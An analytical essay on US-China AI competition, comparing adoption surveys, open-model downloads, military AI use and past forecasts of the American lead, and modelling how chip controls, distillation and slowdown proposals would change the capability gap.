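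The Federal Reserve survey's 54.6% covers only working-age adults, while CNNIC's 42.8% for December 2025 is a share of China's whole population, including small children and the very old. China Innovation Watch, a newsletter, concludes from these figures that China is behind, but they aren't directly comparable. If all of China's 602 million users had been of working age, they would have made up 63% of that group. Some were younger or older, so the true share was lower and could have been above or below the American figure.

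Chinese use has grown since then. *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that CNNIC counted more than 700 million users by the end of June 2026, over half the population. S&P Global (2026) found a higher share, 89%, but it surveyed only adults who were online.

None of these percentages measures how much people use AI or what they gain from it. According to CNNIC, 76% of Chinese users ask AI questions, which may save them a few minutes or replace a web search. The bank Citigroup called adoption "shallow" after its survey found that only a small minority of Chinese users spend several hours with AI. The Wire China, a news magazine, reports that China's top models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones.

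### Companies, AI Plus and robots

Surveys of companies differ even more than surveys of people. Stanford's AI Index reported that 78% of organisations used AI in 2024, citing a worldwide survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. In February of that year, the US Census Bureau found that only 5.4% of American businesses used it. McKinsey asked managers, many of them at large companies, whether their organisation used AI in at least one part of the business. The Census Bureau asked businesses of every size whether they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. When it later widened the question to cover any business function, the share rose from about 10% to about 17%, although companies' actual use of AI had hardly changed.

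The European Union's statistics office found that 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. This figure leaves out the smallest companies, so it doesn't show that Europe is ahead of the United States.

One survey, by the software company SAS in 2024, did ask the same questions in both leading countries. It found that 83% of the Chinese organisations surveyed used generative AI, compared with 65% of the American ones. However, 24% of the American organisations had fully implemented it, compared with 19% of the Chinese, so either country could claim the lead. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reviews several such surveys, finds that they contradict each other, and considers it unclear whether China has an advantage in diffusion.

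The Chinese government has made adoption an official goal. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 calls for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan doesn't define what these percentages measure, so officials will have a lot of freedom to decide whether they have met the targets. A later plan for manufacturing is easier to check because it calls for 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 model applications by 2027, but a factory can install an agent that counts toward the target and then barely use it.

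Officials most readily quote CNNIC's count of 700 million users as a sign of progress. ThePrint objects that user numbers don't measure whether AI Plus is achieving its main purpose of making companies more productive. Comparing output, costs or defects in similar factories with and without AI would be better evidence.

Industrial robots are easier to count than software users. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 295,000 new robots in Chinese factories in 2024 and about 34,000 in American ones. China installed more than the rest of the world combined, which weakens Ding's claim that Chinese businesses are slow to adopt robots. But China has more than 100 million factory workers and the United States has about 13 million, so the two countries installed roughly the same number of robots per worker. Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use little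 or no AI, but the count shows that Chinese factories can install new machinery on a huge scale, which should help them adopt AI later.

### How widely each country's models have spread

Chinese models may spread around the world even if Chinese companies use AI less than American companies do. When a German company runs a Chinese model on its own computers, most of the economic gain goes to Germany. China may gain influence, because engineers learn its tools and build on its designs, but the developer earns nothing from the download itself.

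In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026 the totals were 1.15 billion for China, 723 million for the United States and 163 million for Europe. Developers who adapt existing models have also switched to Chinese ones, which were the starting point for 70% of new adaptations in February 2026.

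China's lead in downloads depends on one company, Alibaba, whose Qwen models account for 942 million of China's 1.15 billion. Without them, China would have about 208 million, less than half the total for Meta's Llama models. Qwen's total is high partly because Alibaba releases many small models, which people download most. Lambert and Brand found that large American models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss were doing far better than usual for their size, while the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 were doing worse.

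Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and runs it for 50,000 employees adds one. The count leaves out downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope. Lambert and Brand argue that the broad trend in downloads is still accurate because other measures of use show the same pattern.

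One of those measures comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many different models through a single account. Akimitsu reports that Chinese models handled about 66% of its activity in July 2026 and American models 33%. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to compare models or switch to a cheaper one, so these figures don't measure China's share of the world market, although people have quoted them that way. The data leave out people who use ChatGPT in a browser, large companies that buy Claude directly or through a cloud provider, and the hundreds of millions of people who use Chinese apps in China.

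OpenRouter also counts tokens rather than money, which favours cheap models. Suppose customers bought 66 tokens from Chinese developers for every 33 from American ones, and the American models cost ten times as much per token. Customers would then spend five times as much on the American models, and China's share of spending would be 17%.

Use also varies between places and professions. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) found that DeepSeek was strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and was growing quickly in Africa. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that American and Chinese scientists mention Chinese open models at similar rates. American patents hardly mention them, even though researchers at American companies work with them. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and compliance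 rules discourage companies from admitting that they use these models. Companies may also avoid Chinese models in the products they patent, and the patent data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Military use

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that whether armed forces adopt an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much they have to change their organisation. Rich countries can quickly copy an expensive weapon that fits into their existing forces. An innovation that requires new kinds of units, training and careers is harder for them to adopt, because officers who rose under the old system often resist it.

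Navies needed both money and organizational change to use aircraft carriers well. Britain built the first ones, but for years its navy used aircraft mainly to support battleships. The American and Japanese navies learned to use carriers as their main striking force, and both overtook Britain. Suicide bombing, another of Horowitz's cases, costs very little, yet some long-established armed groups never adopted it because it didn't fit how they recruited and fought.

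AI models are cheap compared with ships, and armed forces can often buy them from commercial companies. If Horowitz is right, organisational change will be the main obstacle to using them for both the United States and China. Commanders have to share data between services, decide when to trust a model's advice, and train people to work without the model when an enemy jams the network.

Procurement records give some idea of what China's armed forces want. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Many of the suppliers were private companies or universities rather than the traditional state-owned arms makers. But a contract doesn't show that the product worked or that any unit uses it, and the most secret purchases are missing from the public record.

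Delivery can lag far behind a plan, as one American drone programme did. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, which was meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds, according to press reports. The United States had the world's best AI models throughout that period, but they did little to help with slow testing, unsuitable designs or factories that could not build drones fast enough.

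Exercises can show whether a unit has changed how it works. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used Maven, a system that uses AI to find possible targets in images and other data, in a long series of exercises. The Georgetown centre reported in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is rough, because an exercise is easier than a war and the estimate came from people involved with the system. Still, the corps had spent years changing its procedures and giving software engineers feedback, which is the kind of organisational effort Horowitz describes.

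American forces have also used Maven in combat. In February 2024 a US Central Command official said it had helped to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, with people checking its suggestions. This shows that American units use AI in real operations, but not that it made the strikes more accurate. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no similar evidence about its forces. Outsiders mostly see the exercises that Chinese state media choose to show. Analysts who find more evidence of American adoption should consider that it is easier to observe. Ukraine has no frontier model of its own, and its drone units suggest that urgent need can matter more for adoption than money or the best technology.

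China's September 2025 parade in Beijing showed that it had built new drones and uncrewed vehicles, but not how many it had, whether they could communicate under jamming, or whether ordinary units had trained with them. Model benchmarks are similarly limited. They measure how well a model does on prepared tasks with a working connection, but a brigade may have no access to that model, no permission to give it secret data, or no officer willing to act on its answers. To compare two countries' forces, an analyst would need to know how many units train with AI regularly, how quickly they receive software updates, and how well they perform against an opponent trying to disrupt them.

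### A better model against faster adoption

Suppose country A has the best AI models and country B's models are always six months behind. A worker in A who uses AI saves two hours a week at the start, and this weekly saving grows by one hour each year as the models improve. A worker in B who uses AI gets the same savings six months later. In both countries 20% of workers use AI at the start, and the share then grows by 5 percentage points a year in A and 10 in B.

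| Year | Users in A | Hours saved per user in A | Total per 100 workers in A | Users in B | Hours saved per user in B | Total per 100 workers in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.0 | 40 | 20% | 1.5 | 30 |
| 1 | 25% | 3.0 | 75 | 30% | 2.5 | 75 |
| 2 | 30% | 4.0 | 120 | 40% | 3.5 | 140 |
| 3 | 35% | 5.0 | 175 | 50% | 4.5 | 225 |

Country B matches Country A in weekly hours saved after one year, and after about 22 months it has saved more hours in total. By year 3 it saves 29% more hours each week than A, even though its models are still six months behind.

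The result depends on how quickly the models become more useful. If the hours saved per user doubled every year, a six-month lag would always reduce B's benefit per user by 29%, and B would need 41% more users to make up for it. With the same growth in adoption, B would catch up with A only after about two years and ten months. If A instead sold its best models to B, B would overtake A almost immediately.

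Adding up hours also assumes that many small gains are worth as much as a few large ones. That is reasonable for office work, but not for breaking into a well-defended network, where one team with the better model may succeed and a thousand teams with the weaker one may all fail.

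## Forecasting how long a lead will last

Some forecasts about the American lead over China are now old enough to check. Most forecasters gave a date but did not say how they would measure the lead, so whoever scores the forecast has to choose a measure.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In November 2017, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a conference in Washington that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, surpass it by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. He was roughly repeating the target dates in a plan the Chinese government had published that July.

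Early in 2024, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said China was at least two years behind in generative AI. Shao (2024) agreed in *A trip to Shanghai's AI mega-conference* after seeing the products on show. That November, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2024) predicted in *The State of Chinese AI* that Chinese developers would match every Western achievement but always stay "just 6 months behind". In April 2025, RAND expected parity within the year. In July 2026, scaling01 expected China to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027.

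| Forecast | Measure used for the score | Later measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt: China level by 2020 | None that covers 2020 | None | No score possible |
| Schmidt: China ahead by 2025 | ECI, best models at the end of 2025 | China 8.7 points behind | Wrong |
| Tsai: at least two years behind | Epoch AI's lag | 14 months at most since 2023 | Too long |
| Gwern: always about six months behind | Epoch AI's lag | 7 to 8½ months at the end of 2025, six on average in 2026 | Close |
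| RAND: level during 2025 | ECI, best models at the end of 2025 | China 8.7 points behind | Wrong |
| scaling01: Mythos Preview's level in March 2027 | ECI | Not yet due | Open |

Other measures would change some of these results. In CAISI's December 2025 tests, the best Chinese model trailed GPT-5 by only half a point on MMLU-Pro, so RAND's forecast came true on that benchmark. Schmidt's forecast for 2025 was wrong when judged by the best model, but by then China was installing far more industrial robots than the United States, and developers were downloading more Chinese open-weight models than American ones.

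Tsai's estimate was too long on either reading. He may have meant that China would need two more years to reach the American level of early 2024, but DeepSeek's R1 reached that level in about one. R1 scored nine points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of mid-2024.

The wrong forecasts may have relied too much on the most recent news. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from a think tank that Schmidt later founded, gives approximate ECI gaps, read from a chart, of 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Tsai spoke a few months after the 26-point gap, and RAND published its forecast three months after the 3-point gap.

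Gwern's forecast was the most accurate, but some of the reasoning behind it has not held up. Gwern saw no exciting new models in China and thought demand for AI there was weak. R1 came out two months later, and hundreds of millions of Chinese people now use AI. Gwern had called the argument an "extreme bear case" and did not hold it strongly.

scaling01's forecast may prove too slow. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, and AISI found it about level with Mythos 5 on simulated cyberattacks. Raschka puts the model 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, which means its closest American match came out at the end of June or later. By then Anthropic had already released Claude Fable 5, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls the first public model in the Mythos class. On Raschka's scores, then, China seems to have reached that level about five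 months ahead of scaling01's date. But scaling01 made the forecast for the ECI, and only an ECI score can settle it.

Five forecasters are too few to show who forecasts well. But predicting a lead close to the recent average has been more accurate than predicting parity or a lead of several years.

### A simple model of the gap

A small model can show why a lag might stay about the same for years. It is an illustration, not an estimate:

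dG/dt = v − u − kG

- G is the capability gap in ECI points, and dG/dt is how fast it grows, in points a year.
- v is the leader's speed. Epoch AI's recent figure for the frontier is 14 points a year.
- u is the follower's own speed, meaning how fast it would advance if it had nobody to copy. The example uses 8 points a year.
- k is the pull from copying. With k = 0.75, the follower gains an extra 0.75 points a year for every point it is behind. This includes distillation, published methods, hired staff and anything else the follower gains because someone else is ahead.

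The gap stops changing when dG/dt is zero:

G = (v − u) ÷ k = (14 − 8) ÷ 0.75 = 8 points

At a gap of 8 points, copying adds 6 points a year to the follower's own 8, so both countries advance by 14 points a year and the gap stays constant. At that rate, the follower is about seven months behind, which is close to the lag Epoch AI has measured.

Halving k would eventually double the gap from 8 to 16 points and the lag from 7 to 14 months. After one year the gap would be 10.5 points, and it would take 22 months to reach 12. A government that restricted copying and saw little change after a year could wrongly conclude that the policy had failed.

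If the leader stopped completely, the follower would close the 8 points in

ln(1 + kG ÷ u) ÷ k = ln(1.75) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.75 years

or about nine months. This is longer than the seven-month lag because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer.

The real gap has moved much more abruptly than the model predicts. Starting from 26 points in September 2023, the model predicts a gap of about 15 points in January 2025, but SCSP's chart shows 3. Starting from 3 points, it predicts 5 by November 2025, but the chart shows 9. AI capabilities jump when new systems are released, and the frontier advanced faster after the first reasoning models.

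A more serious problem for policy is that different values of u and k can produce the same gap. All three followers in this table are 8 points behind a leader moving at 14 points a year:

| Follower's own speed (u) | Pull from copying (k) | Gap after a year with no copying | Time to catch up if the leader stops | Time to catch up if the leader halves its speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.375 | 11 points | 8 months | 18 months |
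| 8 | 0.75 | 14 points | 9 months | 31 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 20 points | 16 months | Never |

Benchmarks can't show which row describes China, because the gap is the same in all three. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark data alone cannot separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation. Many policy disagreements stem from different views about which row is closest to the truth.

### Tighter or looser chip controls

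Chip controls mainly affect the follower's own speed, u, because a developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and train fewer models. If tighter controls cut u from 8 to 6, the gap would settle at 10.7 points, a lag of about nine months. This matches the lag in Ahmed's warning of November 2026 only by coincidence. If looser controls raised u to 10, the lag would fall to less than five months.

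Nobody has measured how much the controls change u. RAND argues that the controls have slowed China substantially despite repeated failures. The first rules, issued in 2022, let Nvidia sell slightly modified chips, including the H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. Chinese companies later stockpiled several years' supply of high-bandwidth memory after news of upcoming restrictions leaked.

RAND also expected the controls to matter more as training runs grow. China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s, and the larger cluster would use more energy and be harder to run. Gwern similarly argued that chips smuggled in small, scattered batches don't help much with a frontier training run, which needs a large number of chips working together in one place. But Gwern thought that lifting the controls would not change the overall situation, because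 Chinese companies lacked the will to invest.

The gap in chips may widen further. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports a projection that Huawei's total computing power will fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. If this doubled the ratio between the two countries' computing power, the formula based on compute ratios would add about three months to the lag. The actual effect would be smaller because China also uses imported, smuggled and rented chips.

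Controls may also encourage copying. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found increasingly sophisticated methods for training Chinese models on the output of American ones, partly to offset the chip controls. If controls cut u from 8 to 6 but also raise k from 0.75 to 1, the gap stays at 8 points.

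Anthropic, in its *2028* paper of May 2026, hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the model, at the frontier's current speed, a 12-month lead is 14 points and a 24-month lead is 28. To widen the gap from 8 points to 14 in two years, the United States would have to hold China to 11 points a year from all sources, compared with 14 now. To reach 28 points, it would have to hold China to 4 points a year. The shorter lead seems achievable with much stricter enforcement. The longer one would require Chinese progress to slow by about 70%, unless American progress sped up a lot.

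*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, compares Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma and accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence. Anthropic's paper describes only two futures, one with a commanding American lead and one without. If China's lag stays at about seven months, as it has for most of the past three years, it would not fit the first future.

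### Limits on distillation

Blocking distillation would reduce k but not bring it to zero, because Chinese developers would still have papers, experienced staff and the knowledge of what is possible. If distillation accounts for a third of the effect of copying, blocking distillation completely would cut k to 0.5. The gap would then settle at 12 points, a lag of about ten months.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that the effect would be small. Its author accepts that answers from frontier models give a new model a very good start at reasoning, but doesn't think distillation is the main source of Chinese progress. A developer that already has strong models can generate much of this material itself, which supports the argument. But Anthropic attributes a huge number of requests to Chinese companies, and making them would be an odd use of time and money if the answers were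 of little value.

A ban on distillation would also affect some companies more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, written in June after visits to most of the leading Chinese developers, disputes the idea that the whole country advances by distilling, because Anthropic had accused only three of many companies. By September, American agencies had accused six. The national lag depends on the best model, so if even one strong developer relied little on distillation, a ban would affect the national lag less than it affected the average company.

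American developers can make copying harder without banning anyone. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning. A student model can then be trained on the answers but not on the steps that led to them. Blocking accounts is harder. SCSP describes relay services, called "transfer stations", that hide who is sending a request, and cites about 49,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to Chinese developers. Many relay customers may have no interest in distillation and just want a model that is not sold where they live.

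### When AI speeds up the leader's research

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If this raises the leader's speed from 14 to 20 points a year and the follower's own speed stays at 8, the gap doubles from 8 to 16 points. The lag grows proportionally less, from seven months to just under ten, because the leader now covers each point in less time.

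The follower can also use AI for research. If v and u both double, the gap in points still doubles, but the lag stays at seven months. However fast the leader moves, the lag in this model cannot settle above 1 ÷ k years, which is 16 months when k is 0.75.

If AI progress sped up, each month of lead would mean a larger gap in capability. According to scaling01, the length of software task that AI models can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a leader seven months ahead can handle tasks more than three times as long as the follower can. If the doubling time fell to two months, a leader with the same seven-month lead could handle tasks 11 times as long.

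The model could also be wrong in assuming that the leader's speed doesn't depend on its lead. A better model might speed up research, which would produce a still better model. Suppose each point of lead adds a points a year to the leader's speed. The gap would then settle at

G = (v − u) ÷ (k − a)

With a = 0.25, the gap settles at 12 points instead of 8. If a were 0.75 or more, the gap would keep growing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a belief in this kind of lead, in which the first country to build human-level AI gains irreversible dominance, partly motivated the Biden administration's chip controls.

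So far, the evidence doesn't show a runaway lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a June model's hacking ability four months later, and Amodei says AI was already speeding up American research during that period. But the companies' best internal models are not public, and the speed-up may be too recent to show in released ones.

If Parrack is right that a lead in computing power turns into a lead in speed, the leader would move faster even with models no better than the follower's, and copying would do little to offset that advantage.

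### A deliberate slowdown

On 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer argued that people deciding whether to slow AI down should ask how the gap between the United States and China would change if American companies slowed down and China did not, rather than how many months behind China is. Some of China's ability comes from the United States, including through the training environments Chinese companies buy and the help their researchers get from American models. China would have less of this to draw on if American progress slowed. They think distillation deserves the most attention, because it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to restrict.

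How long a lead lasts after the leader slows down depends on how much the follower relies on copying, as the three followers in the earlier table show. If the leader halves its speed, the follower that makes most of its own progress catches up in 18 months. The one that relies almost entirely on copying never catches up, and the gap settles at about 3 points. The middle follower catches up in 31 months, or 44 if the pull from copying is halved when the slowdown begins. An American government that wanted more time for safety could therefore gain a lot by restricting copying first.

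The lag in months becomes misleading during a slowdown because it can grow while the lead is shrinking. If the leader stops improving, its last model keeps getting older as the follower approaches it. In the middle case, the lag rises from seven months to nine just before the follower catches up, although the gap in points has shrunk to almost nothing.

### Amodei's position and the objections to it

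Amodei wants to slow progress without stopping it. In his September essay, he proposes that companies admit independent evaluators, that democratic countries then coordinate on safety standards and limits on speed, and that the United States seek as much agreement with China as possible. In November he wrote that a full pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He wants to keep the chip controls, and Mowshowitz reports that he supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

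In the model, this plan lowers v and relies on the controls to keep u low. To keep its 8-point lead after slowing from 14 to 10 points a year, the United States would have to cut China's own speed from 8 to 4, or cut copying by two thirds. Either would be hard to achieve with controls that smugglers and remote access already weaken. A short delay would reduce the lead much less. Even a complete stop of six weeks would shrink it by about 1.6 points, and the leader would regain half of that within 11 months.

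In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) opposes any slowdown. Parrack thinks slowing would do the United States little harm, given its advantage in computing power, but considers what would happen if export controls failed or the country lost its lead by accident. Failed export controls seem the more serious risk, since Parrack's argument depends on China staying short of chips.

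In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei never explains which capabilities the country needs to lead in, by how much, or for how long. He says Amodei also doesn't explain how a small advantage in models would turn into military dominance, and he asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. Without answers to these questions, nobody can say how much of the lead the United States could safely give up.

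Other critics think Amodei's plan would slow AI far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) criticizes the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for AI research. Even if AI needs six more generations of models to reach a critical level once it starts to improve itself, which he considers optimistic, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

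Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then push to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Based on the model, such a pause would probably have to be short. In the middle case, the United States would have nine months to reach an agreement before China caught up, and less if China makes most of its progress independently.

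An agreement would also have to appeal to China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be prepared to use threats to get a mutual deal. In the model, a mutual slowdown would narrow the gap. If both countries halved their own speeds, the gap would eventually shrink from 8 points to 4, although the lag would still be seven months. If both stopped completely and copying continued, China would be less than 4 points behind after a year. American negotiators could use the narrower gap to persuade China, but it would also make the deal harder to defend at home.
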